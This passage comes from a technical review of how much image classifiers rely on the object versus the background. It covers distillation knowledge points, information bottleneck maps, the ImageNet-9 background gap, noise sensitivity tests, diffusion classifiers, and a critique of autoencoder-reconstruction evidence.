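The threshold b is 0.25 for AlexNet and 0.2 for the other networks. A threshold of 0.2 is lenient, because a cell qualifies if it tolerates about 18% less noise than a typical background cell. The table shows average counts per image at the first fully connected layer. The mammal photographs come from an ImageNet object-detection set, and Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday scenes.

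| Photographs | Network | Training | Points on object | Points on background | Share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | VGG-16 | Distilled | 43.77 | 8.73 | 0.84 |
| Birds | VGG-16 | Ordinary | 22.50 | 11.27 | 0.68 |
| Mammals | VGG-16 | Distilled | 56.29 | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| Mammals | VGG-16 | Ordinary | 36.06 | 7.71 | 0.83 |
| Pascal VOC | VGG-16 | Distilled | 42.26 | 11.54 | 0.80 |
| Pascal VOC | VGG-16 | Ordinary | 26.87 | 8.26 | 0.76 |
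| Birds | ResNet-152 | Distilled | 44.81 | 12.09 | 0.79 |
| Birds | ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 45.62 | 10.68 | 0.81 |

Most points lie on the object even in ordinary networks. These shares don't account for how much of the image the object covers, but we can roughly correct for that in the mammal photographs. Cheng and colleagues cropped them to 1.5 times the bounding box in each direction and treated everything inside the box as foreground. The box therefore covers about 114 of the 256 cells, assuming the edge of the photograph didn't cut the crop short. On that assumption, the ordinary VGG-16 has knowledge points in 32% of the object's cells and 5% of the background's, compared with 49% and 2% for the distilled network. An object cell was thus about six times as likely as a background cell to contain a knowledge point in the ordinary network, and over twenty times as likely in the distilled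 one.

The gap between distilled and ordinary networks may also come from the teachers' earlier training. The teachers in this comparison had trained on ImageNet before they were trained on birds or mammals, while the ordinary networks were trained from scratch, so the students could have benefited indirectly from more than a million additional photographs. In a smaller comparison, Cheng and colleagues used teachers that were also trained from scratch. The student VGG-16 then had 29.57 points on the bird, against 22.50 for the ordinary network, a gain about a third as large as the original one. On mammals, the student had slightly fewer object points than the ordinary network (35.98 against 36.47), though a slightly larger share of its points lay on the object.

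*Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, the extended version of this work, tests whether the counts depend on the settings. With a grid of 8 by 8 cells, the share of points on the bird is 0.80 for the distilled VGG-16 and 0.67 for the ordinary one. With 28 by 28 cells, the shares are 0.90 and 0.72. The distilled network still has the larger share when the threshold is changed to 0.15 or 0.25, although at 0.15 it also has more points on the background than the ordinary one.

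The choice of layer makes more difference. The extended study also examined the last convolutional layer of networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary VGG-16 had 65% of its points on the object, and the student of another VGG-16 had 63%. Distillation no longer had an advantage in this layer, and students generally had more background points than ordinary networks.

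The definition of a knowledge point has a more basic weakness. It compares each cell with the background average, so a low background count can mean either that the network doesn't use the background or that it uses all of it about equally. Suppose that every background cell tolerates noise of 0.02, while half of the object's cells tolerate 0.015 and the other half 0.03. No background cell tolerates less noise than the background average, so none counts as a knowledge point. The object cells at 0.015 do count, because log(0.02/0.015) is 0.29, and the share of points on the object is therefore 1. Yet concentration is −0.06, because the layer is on average slightly more sensitive to the background.

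### Pricing information in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, also use noise, but they add it to the features of one layer and judge its effect by the classifier's final answer. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, therefore comes closer than SID to measuring what the classifier needs for its label. In place of each feature value R, the bottleneck passes on

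$$Z = aR + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with the mean and variance that the feature normally has. At a = 1 the feature passes through intact, and at a = 0 only noise gets through. For each photograph, the method looks for the values of a that minimise

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\,L_{\text{info}}$$

The first term is the classification error, which rises if the noise destroys evidence that the classifier needs. The second is the amount of information that the bottleneck lets through, weighted by β. The search begins with almost no noise and takes ten steps. By the end, the classifier usually assigns the correct label a probability close to 1, even though noise has replaced much of the feature map.

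The amount of information depends both on a and on how unusual the feature value is. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 that takes the value r, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-a)^2 + a^2r^2 - 1\big] - \log(1-a)$$

nats. At a = 0.5, a value of 1 costs 0.64 bits and a value of 2 costs 1.18 bits, while at a = 0 the cost is zero. Adding up the costs of all the features at each position gives a map of the image. In one photograph of monkeys, VGG-16's map reaches 3 bits per pixel on the faces and is close to zero on the tree.

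This calculation can overstate the information that passes but can't understate it, so a region where it gives zero is unnecessary for the prediction. As Schulz and colleagues point out, the classifier may still use that region when no noise is added. In a photograph of two jays, either bird may be enough for the prediction, so the method may keep one and discard the other. It may discard useful leaves for the same reason. Each position in a middle layer also draws on a patch of neighbouring pixels, so some information from the leaves can get through at positions on the bird's outline.

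Schulz and colleagues report a result relevant to the checkerboards in Palacio's reconstructions. When they placed the bottleneck in an early layer of ResNet-50, the map showed a regular grid. They attribute the grid to pooling and to convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time, both of which skip parts of their input, and they blur the mask to remove it. For their main tests they placed the bottleneck in a later layer, where the maps favoured the object. The same classifier can therefore show a regular grid near the input and a preference for objects in later layers.

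To measure the preference, they took 11,849 ImageNet validation photographs in which the bounding boxes cover less than 33% of the frame. For a box containing n pixels, they calculated what share of the n highest-scoring pixels on the map lie inside it. The last column below uses ResNet-50's average score to give a rough estimate of how many times as likely a pixel inside the box is to be among the highest-scoring as a pixel outside it.

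| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inside versus outside, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.259 | 0.276 | 1.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 4.4 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.620 | 0.593 | 8.1 |

Unlike the Shanghai experiments, this test uses whole scenes and excludes photographs that the object dominates. All the methods place more of their highest scores on the object than chance would, but about 40% of the bottleneck's highest-scoring pixels lie outside the box.

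### Does overlap with the object assume the answer?

Schulz and colleagues use the box test to rank methods, counting a larger overlap as a better map. This is reasonable only if the classifier relies mainly on the object, so it would be circular to cite the winning score as evidence that it does. They recognise the problem in their example of a locomotive. If a map highlights the tracks instead of the train, the method may have failed, or the classifier may be using the tracks, in which case a correct map gets a poor score. Lapuschkin uses the ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside it, and treats a poor score as a finding about the classifier. This is legitimate if there are independent grounds for trusting the map.

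Schulz and colleagues provide some evidence for the bottleneck method's maps that does not depend on the object boxes. In their degradation test, they replace small tiles of the photograph with a constant value, first from most to least important according to the map, then in reverse. If the map is good, the classifier's score drops quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, wherever the object is. The bottleneck method did best on VGG-16 and about equal best on ResNet-50. They also used this test to choose the method's settings, so they did not tune it to match the boxes. They also replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The bottleneck's maps changed substantially, as they should, while those of two other methods stayed much the same even after most of the network was random.

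The degradation test also shows why overlap is an unreliable measure of how strong the preference is. On ResNet-50, with tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, guided Grad-CAM scores 0.577 and the bottleneck 0.571. The two methods are about equally good at identifying the tiles that matter, but guided Grad-CAM puts 47% of its highest-scoring pixels in the box and the bottleneck puts 62% there. Part of the difference may come from the shape of the maps. The bottleneck's smoothed mask tends to mark whole areas, and a compact patch on a bird fits a rectangle better than scattered edges do. There is good evidence that these two networks favour the object, but whether the estimated preference is fourfold or eightfold depends on the method.

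The work of Ma and colleagues is circular more in its interpretation than in its measurement. Calculating concentration requires only the noise levels and the outline of the object, and the value would be negative if a layer were more sensitive to the leaves. But their proof that high concentration means efficient processing assumes that the foreground carries much more information about the label than the background. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't suit tasks that depend on the background, but the measurement should help to decide whether recognising a jay is such a task for a given classifier. Cheng and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat points on the background as irrelevant to the task, although a network that had learned that jays live in trees would have such points because trees help it to recognise jays.

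### Newer models

Several recent studies use different measures to compare the object with the background in current image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) tests how accurately the colours of the object and the background can be read from an encoder's output. On its scale of object selectivity, where higher scores favour the object, encoders trained on images paired with text scored 0.12 to 0.14. Those trained on class labels, or trained to match their own outputs for different views of an image, scored 0.07 to 0.11. Two masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, scored 0.02 and 0.00.

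The masked autoencoders are a useful control, because if object colours were simply easier to read in these photographs, all the encoders should show the same advantage. The encoders differ, which suggests that the preference comes largely from what a model learns to do. However, the study covers only one property, and it measures whether the colour can be recovered from the output, not whether a classifier would use it.

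The training images also affect how much a model relies on the object. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025) trained models without labels, either on the whole field of view or on a crop around the point where a person was looking. In a test that removes either the object or the background, models trained on an intermediate crop of 336 pixels relied more on the object and less on the background. A crop of 112 pixels gave the lowest recognition accuracy, probably because it discarded too much of the image.

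The object's share can rise without the network discarding any of the background. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) shows this with two feature vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), in which the first number belongs to the object and the other two to the background. If energy is the sum of squares, the energies of the two vectors add up to 2 for the object and 2 for the background, so the object's share is 50%. The sum of the vectors is (2, 1, 1), which has an energy of 4 for the object and still 2 for the background. The object's share has risen to 67% because its parts reinforced each other, while the background lost nothing. The study therefore measures the change in each region separately, and in one experiment on pet photographs it found both reinforcement of the object and cancellation of the background. Concentration is ambiguous in the same way, and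 reporting the average SID of each region as well would resolve the ambiguity.

A more direct way to test whether a model has discarded the background is to remove it from the image. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and found that the background still affected them. Removing it improved performance by about 11 to 12% in the models' intermediate features and by 4 to 5% in their answers, probably because this also removed distracting objects. Blurring the background helped even more. When the study masked the object, leaving only its silhouette, the models did better with the background than without it, so they were using the background as evidence.

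## The view that classifiers draw heavily on the background

Removing or replacing part of a photograph tests whether a classifier needs a region to label the image, or can label it from that region alone, without relying on a reconstruction or an importance map. Such tests have repeatedly found that classifiers use the background. But accuracy on backgrounds alone ranges from under 1% to over 50%, because the tests differ in the number of classes, what covers the object and whether the network had trained on such images.

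### A network trained only on backgrounds

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the objects' bounding boxes in ImageNet photographs and trained an AlexNet on what was left. They excluded training photographs in which the object took up more than half the frame, which left 289,031 images. On the 50,000 validation photographs, also with the boxes blacked out, the network got 14.4% right, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Another AlexNet, trained on the contents of the boxes, got 60.8% of the cropped objects right, slightly more than the 58.2% that an ordinary AlexNet got on whole photographs.

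To compare the networks with people, Zhu and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and gave volunteers 256 images, at about two minutes each.

| Images | Network trained on such images | People |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| Backgrounds only | 41.7% | 18.4% |

People did 6 points better than the network on objects and 23 points worse on backgrounds. The comparison is a little unfair, because the network had been trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out photographs and the volunteers had not. With only 256 images, the lead on objects is also much less certain than the deficit on backgrounds.

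A network trained on backgrounds shows what information they contain, but an ordinary network may not use it. Zhu and colleagues also ran the ordinary AlexNet on the blacked-out photographs, and it got only 3.8% right, which is 38 times chance but about a quarter of the background-trained network's accuracy. This figure may understate how much the ordinary network uses the background, because its training photographs contained no large black rectangles, and an unfamiliar rectangle can spoil a prediction by itself. The background-trained network had the opposite problem with whole photographs, which showed objects where its training images had black rectangles. It got only 4.3% of them right, although the entire background was still there.

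The background also adds little once the object is visible. When Zhu and colleagues combined the scores of the object network and the background network, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.8%. This gain understates the background's contribution, because the object network's boxes already included some background in their corners. But most of the information the background gives about the label seems to be available from the object too.

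### How ImageNet-9 separates the object from the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of test images that deals with some of these problems. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. The researchers located the objects with bounding boxes, and where they needed an exact outline they used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They then made seven altered versions of the photographs.

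| Version | In place of the object | In place of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | Background from another photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | Background from a photograph of a random class |
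| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | Background from the next class in a fixed order |

A jay might stand on a beach from a photograph of a gull in Mixed-Same, and on a road from a photograph of a lorry in Mixed-Rand.

The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the three versions without an object. Chance is 11.1%.

| Version | Trained and tested on this version | Trained on this version, tested on whole photographs | Trained on whole photographs, tested on this version |
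|---|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-T | 50.3% | 49.1% | 40.5% |
| Only-BG-B | 54.3% | 42.1% | 32.9% |
| No-FG | 70.9% | 48.9% | 42.2% |

Networks trained only on backgrounds classify 40 to 50% of whole photographs correctly. The last column is more relevant to whether classifiers normally use the background, because it covers a network with ordinary training. That network classifies 33 to 42% of images correctly with the object removed, so it has learned to use backgrounds without being forced to.

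The table also shows how much a cut-out can reveal about the missing object. No-FG leaves a black, object-shaped area, and a network trained on such images scores about 20 points more than one trained on Only-BG-T. Part of that advantage may come from the extra background between the outline and the box, but a bird's silhouette clearly carries information about the bird. A filled rectangle removes the silhouette, though its size and proportions can still indicate the class. Xiao and colleagues estimated this effect using networks trained on images whose backgrounds carried no information about the label. On Only-BG-T, a network trained on Only-FG scored 22.6% and one trained on Mixed-Rand scored 14.6%. The box alone could therefore be worth between 4 and 12 points above chance. The ordinary network scores 29 points above chance on the same images, so most of its score must come from the background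 itself.

### The background gap

Pasted images look unnatural. They have rough edges, the light falls from the wrong side, and traces of the old background cling to the object. A classifier might fail on a jay pasted onto a road for any of these reasons. Xiao and colleagues control for them with the background gap:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

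Both versions contain pasted objects with the same flaws, but differ in whether the new background comes from the object's class. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one trained on an enlarged set of photographs from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
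| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy falls by 19.9 points from whole photographs to images with random backgrounds, but 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. Pasting does not account for all of the 13.9 points, because a background from the right class can still be unsuitable, such as a gull's beach behind a jay. Only the remaining 6.0 points are clearly due to the class of the background.

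Among the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain this difference. Using more training images hardly changed the gap, and splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced it by only 2.3 points.

The same control casts doubt on one of their better-known results, that about 35% of test photographs require the background. They counted a photograph if the ordinary network classified the whole photograph correctly but misclassified its Mixed-Rand version. That network scored 86.0% on whole photographs, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the drop from whole photographs to Mixed-Rand occurs even with a background of the right class. The share of photographs that need a suitable background is probably nearer 20%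 than 35%.

Training can remove the dependence on the background. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, which leaves no gap. It classified only 73.2% of whole photographs correctly, though some of that loss in accuracy must come from training only on pasted images. The result suggests that the gap arises because backgrounds help networks classify the training photographs, and that it is not built into the network's design.

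### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Xiao and colleagues also looked for backgrounds that would mislead the classifier about each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier return the background's class instead of the object's. A few backgrounds did this unusually often, and the most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

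The 87.5% is the share of images for which at least one of the many backgrounds tried made the classifier go wrong. When the backgrounds were random, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes still got 75.6% right. The 87.5% is relevant to someone worried about an attacker, who can choose the background, but much less relevant to how a classifier treats an ordinary photograph.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, limited the search and found a much smaller effect. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with object masks, and paired each kind of object with a different kind of background. Li used twenty classifiers to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, then tested other classifiers on that pairing with new photographs. To control for the effect of pasting, Li pasted each object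 back into its own surroundings and kept only the classifiers whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by no more than eight. For the 14 that passed, accuracy fell 6.6 points, from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one. The classifiers chose among eight labels, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

Most of the loss came from a few combinations, especially airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li also measured accuracy with each object on plain grey. Compared with grey, the classifiers used in the search lost 51 points on airplanes in front of buildings but 4 on airplanes in front of clouds. Their accuracy on dogs fell by at most 2 points on any background.

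Part of the explanation may be that the classifiers had learned to expect airplanes in the sky. But unfamiliarity seems a better explanation for the truck than for the airplane, since buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs and the sea appears in only 2% of its truck photographs. These frequencies are only a rough guide, because the classifiers didn't learn their labels from COCO. A building full of straight edges may also make an airplane harder to pick out. A drop in accuracy on a new background can therefore come from clutter as well as from a learned association. The background gap doesn't fully separate the two, because some classes have busier backgrounds than others.

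*DECAF* (You, 2026) raises a related problem with tests that alter images. It audits 72 models on ImageNet-9 using pairs of images with the same object but different backgrounds. Both images gradually go from blurred to clear, and the audit tracks the difference between the model's scores for them. In some pairs the scores diverge while the images are half-revealed but are almost equal once they are complete, which the paper calls fragility. When the images became clear patch by patch instead of all at once, the total reaction grew by nearly 80%. The part that agreed with the final difference barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. A strong reaction to an altered image is therefore weak evidence of reliance on the background unless the effect remains between two complete images, which the background gap measures.

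### Better classifiers and their use of backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models depend on backgrounds less, in the sense that a wrong background does them less harm. Among their ImageNet-trained models, the gap fell from 13.6 points for a small MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet to 7.8 points for the best model, with 80.0%. But accuracy on Only-BG-T rose from 15.7% to 20.6% over the same range, so the better models were also better at guessing the class from the background alone.

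Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same two trends in 32 ready-made networks. They covered the object with a white patch in 31,801 ImageNet validation photographs, excluding those in which it filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the frame. With the object covered, ResNet-18 got 0.89% right and a very large ResNeXt-101 got 5.88%, compared with 74.3% and 87.4% on the unaltered photographs. The stronger network's accuracy was thus over six times as high from the background alone, but less than a fifth higher on the unaltered photographs.

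Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes sometimes miss part of the object, or one of several ants, and that a network may recognise what remains. They therefore compare networks with each other, assuming that such errors affect all of them. But a stronger network is probably better at recognising a leftover ant, so the errors could produce some of the trend. For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues went through the background-only test images by hand and removed those that still showed an object of the class, and background-only accuracy still rose with ImageNet accuracy.

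Sehwag and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the object and replacing the background with plain white or a texture. All the networks lost accuracy, though the stronger ones lost less. On photographs from another collection, VOC12, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. Both replacements remove the original background, so the extra 29 points lost with textures must reflect harm from the textures themselves, not the loss of useful context.

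These trends are compatible if a better network extracts more evidence from every part of the photograph. It can then infer the label from the leaves alone more often, and recognise the jay more reliably when a road replaces the leaves. Li likewise found the largest losses in the classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy. Whether better classifiers "depend less" on backgrounds is therefore partly a matter of definition, since they need a helpful background less often but use one better when the object is missing.

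### Noise in the foreground and in the background

A test of which region matters more has to treat both the same way. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise either to the object or to everything else. They assembled RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with hand-drawn object masks. They froze each model's features and trained only a new final layer, after which every model exceeded 90% accuracy on clean photographs. They tested seven noise levels, with ten random draws at each.

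Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the foreground, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. Suppose a model scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy foreground. The average is 70%, the largest possible difference is 60 points, and RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. If the scores are 95% and 75%, the difference is still 20 points but RFS is 0.67, because accuracies that average 85% can be at most 30 points apart. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

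On average, the models were more sensitive to the foreground. This agrees with the preference for objects that Schulz and colleagues found in their importance maps. Since a large background receives more noise in total, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with noise scaled to the size of the region and got similar results.

Classes varied widely around this average. For photographs of ships and birds, classifiers were often more sensitive to noise in the background than in the object. When Moayeri and colleagues examined images whose importance maps favoured the background, they found water and coastlines behind the ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders around the birds. Yet Ma and colleagues found that the late layers of their bird classifiers favoured the bird. The task may explain part of the difference. A twig helps to tell a bird from a truck but is little help in telling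 a jay from another woodland bird, and Ma and colleagues' networks had to separate 200 species. The task can't be the whole explanation, because the background gap shrank only slightly when Xiao and colleagues made their classes finer.

Training also affected relative foreground sensitivity. ResNets trained to withstand adversarial attacks had the lowest of all the groups, well below that of ordinary ResNets. Greying out the background badly hurt the performance of these networks and of ResNets trained without labels. As the noise level increased, relative foreground sensitivity rose in transformers but stayed about the same in ResNets. The importance maps overlapped with the object to a similar degree across models, so maps like those in the previous section may miss real differences in how much models use the background.

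### Background patches with the object hidden

Many classifiers end by averaging. Their last feature map is a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers hᵢ in each of its N cells. The network averages the cells, and a final linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns the average into class scores. Because the layer is linear, the order of these steps doesn't matter:

$$W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big)+b \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(W h_i+b\big)$$

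The right-hand side gives each cell its own class scores, so a researcher can see what each part of the image contributes without retraining the classifier. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) does this for five ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the percentage of validation photographs in which the correct class had the top score in at least one cell outside the object's bounding box.

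| Classifier | Whole photograph | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin-B | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT-B | 90.3 | 37.9 |

With the object hidden, a quarter to more than a third of photographs still have a background cell that predicts the correct class out of 1,000. The falls are sharp for Swin and MaxViT because both exchange information between distant parts of the image, so their background cells carry evidence from the object until it is hidden.

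A photograph counts towards these percentages if just one of its dozens of cells is correct. They are therefore not accuracies, because the other cells may outweigh that one when the network takes the average. Karjauv also hid everything outside the box, and the share of cells on the object with the correct top class hardly changed, going from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50 and from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin. The background can thus predict the class in many photographs, even though the cells on the object barely depend on it.

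For a few classes, the background was almost always enough. With the object hidden, Swin and MaxViT had a correct background cell in 96 to 98% of photographs of basketballs and of bearskins, the tall fur hats of ceremonial guards. They probably identified the class from the players, courts and uniforms. All five classifiers reached 100% on "web site", but this may reflect the boxes more than the classifiers' use of background, since the part of a web page outside the box is still a web page.

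Hiding the object can also create evidence for it. In ResNet-50, the figure for garden spiders rose from 33.3% to 66.7% when a mask covered the spider. In one such photograph, the cells on the web originally predicted "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" when the spider was masked. Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the cells predicted "spider web" again. Adding the same mask to this spiderless picture made some of them switch to "garden spider" again, whatever the mask's colour. In that photograph, the mask, not the web, caused the "garden spider" prediction. A single example can't show how often this happens, but ResNet-50's figure also rose by 18 points or more for 19 other classes, so a mask may inflate background-only results elsewhere.

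### Diffusion classifiers

In recent work, the classifiers that depend most on the background are built from diffusion models, which normally generate images from text by removing noise step by step. To classify a photograph, a researcher adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise once for each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest prediction error. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier from Stable Diffusion 2 and compared it with OpenCLIP, which matches images to text directly and has the same text encoder. They used six versions of each of 525 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

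| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from a caption of the photograph | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting colours and textures lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 and 19 points respectively. Fathi and colleagues report that OpenCLIP loses about 2 points, but their results show losses of 5.5 and 7.4. The difference between the classifiers is still large, and it is clearest when the background is removed. The diffusion classifier then loses 10 points, while OpenCLIP loses less than half a point. Both are more accurate with a background generated from the class name than with the original, so the background can raise accuracy as well as lower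 it.

Fathi and colleagues attribute the dependence on the background to the scoring rule. The classifier adds up its errors over the whole image, so a large background affects the score more than a small object does. In photographs with a background, the ratio of error on the object to error on the background was 0.40 to 0.50 in the ordinary versions and 0.25 to 0.35 in those with conflicting colours or textures. If the ratio compares total errors, as this explanation implies, its size is unremarkable, because an object that covers 30% of the frame would have a ratio of 0.43 even if the error were the same at every pixel.

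A large error in the background also doesn't necessarily affect the label. The classifier compares errors between labels, so an error of the same size under "jay" and "truck" cancels out. Only background errors that change with the label can influence the choice, and the ratio doesn't isolate them. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence than the error maps. In a smaller test, conflicting textures also reduced the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, from 42.1% to 26.7%.

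## Whether the autoencoder results can show a regional preference at all

Hiding or replacing parts of a photograph shows that classifiers use both the object and the background, in proportions that depend on the classes and the training. Palacio Bustamante inferred instead that a classifier favours no region of its input, because the checkerboards in his reconstructions stay in the same positions from one photograph to the next. That inference is sound only if his scores could have detected a preference and the tuned decoder would have revealed one, and there are reasons to doubt both.

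### What a whole-image score can register

To compute the mutual information between a photograph and its reconstruction, one pairs the original and reconstructed values at each position and counts how often each pair occurs. The counts don't include where in the image the pairs occurred. Shuffling the pixels of both pictures in the same way would therefore leave the score unchanged, even though neither picture would be recognisable.

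Pluim, Maintz and Viergever (2000) point out in *Image Registration by Maximization of Combined Mutual Information and Gradient Information* that mutual information contains no spatial information. In medical imaging, software lines up two scans by searching for the alignment with the highest mutual information. Pluim and colleagues multiplied this score by a term that is higher when strong edges coincide. In one test, searches from 64 starting points ended at 52 different alignments with plain mutual information and at 42 with a normalised version. Adding the edge term reduced these numbers to 4 and 2. Aligning scans is a different task from comparing regions, but the test shows that normalising does not make up for the missing spatial information.

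The average squared error has the same limitation. The errors in this table are invented, for an object that fills 20% of the frame.

| | Error on the object | Error elsewhere | Error over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object preserved better | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0082 |
| No difference | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 |
| Background preserved better | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.0082 |

Mutual information behaves similarly. In the earlier example of a black-and-white image, a reconstruction with 90% of its pixels right scored 0.53 bits. Suppose all the errors fall on the background, so every object pixel is right and 87.5% of the background pixels are. If each region is half black and half white, the object scores 1 bit and the background 0.46 bits, but the whole image still scores 0.53.

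Palacio Bustamante answered the question about objects and backgrounds using the raised between-class nMI, the score for reconstructions of two different photographs. But a decoder that left every object unchanged and added its fixed pattern only to backgrounds would also raise this score. If objects fill 20% of each frame and their positions in the two photographs are unrelated, 64% of the frame (0.8 × 0.8) is background in both, and the patterns match there.

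In the earlier magenta example, where the decoder paints a quarter of all positions, the between-class nMI is 0.52. The score drops to 0.23 if the decoder skips the objects, and to 0 if there is no pattern. Objects in real collections tend to be near the middle, so their backgrounds overlap more and skipping the objects would lower the score less. A raised score therefore shows that a fixed pattern exists, but not whether it covers the objects.

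### Why useless pixels can survive

Palacio and colleagues expect the tuned autoencoder to drop whatever doesn't help the classifier. The loss they minimise does not require this. If L is the classifier's error and x̂ᵢ is pixel i of the reconstruction, the gradient for the decoder's weights φ is a sum over pixels:

$$\nabla_\phi L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i}\,\nabla_\phi \hat{x}_i$$

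The first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel, and the second is how the pixel changes with the decoder's weights. If the classifier ignores a pixel, the first factor is zero and the pixel adds nothing to the sum. The tuning no longer includes the squared error, so nothing then pushes the decoder either to erase the pixel or to preserve it. The pixel will keep the value that the pre-trained decoder gave it unless weight changes made for other pixels also alter it. This is likely to happen to some extent, because a convolutional decoder uses the same kernels across the whole frame.

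Intact leaves behind a jay are therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses leaves. This matters most for VGG16, whose reconstructions stay closest to the originals. Palacio Bustamante takes this closeness to mean that VGG16 preserves more of the input than the other classifiers. But even before tuning, VGG16 was only about four points less accurate on the reconstructions than on the original photographs. Because the decoder started with nearly perfect copies and needed only small corrections, its reconstructions may well have stayed close to the originals even if VGG16 uses little of the image.

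Altered pixels are ambiguous too. The decoder gets the largest gradients where the classifier is most sensitive. It might exaggerate the bars on the jay's wing because stronger bars raise the score for "jay". The squared error on the bird would then rise because the classifier uses the bird.

Methods that penalise information avoid the first of these problems. The information bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues, for example, adds a penalty for every bit that passes, which favours discarding leaves that don't help the prediction. Palacio's decoder can keep those leaves because it has no such penalty.

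### What the decoder receives and can tell apart

The frozen encoder also gives the decoder a great deal of detail about the whole frame. It passes the position of the largest value in every pooling window to the decoder, bypassing the code in the middle of the autoencoder. The code has a sixth as many numbers as the image, so its size alone understates how much information the decoder receives.

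A window covers two by two values, so each position can carry up to 2 bits. The first pooling layer of VGG16 has 64 maps, each with one window for every four pixels of the photograph. The positions can therefore take up to 32 bits per pixel, compared with 24 bits for the pixel's three colour values. They can't hold more information than the photograph, because the encoder computes them from it, and many of them are redundant. But they could still record every edge in the frame in detail. The encoder sends them for the leaves as well as the bird, whether or not the classifier needs them.

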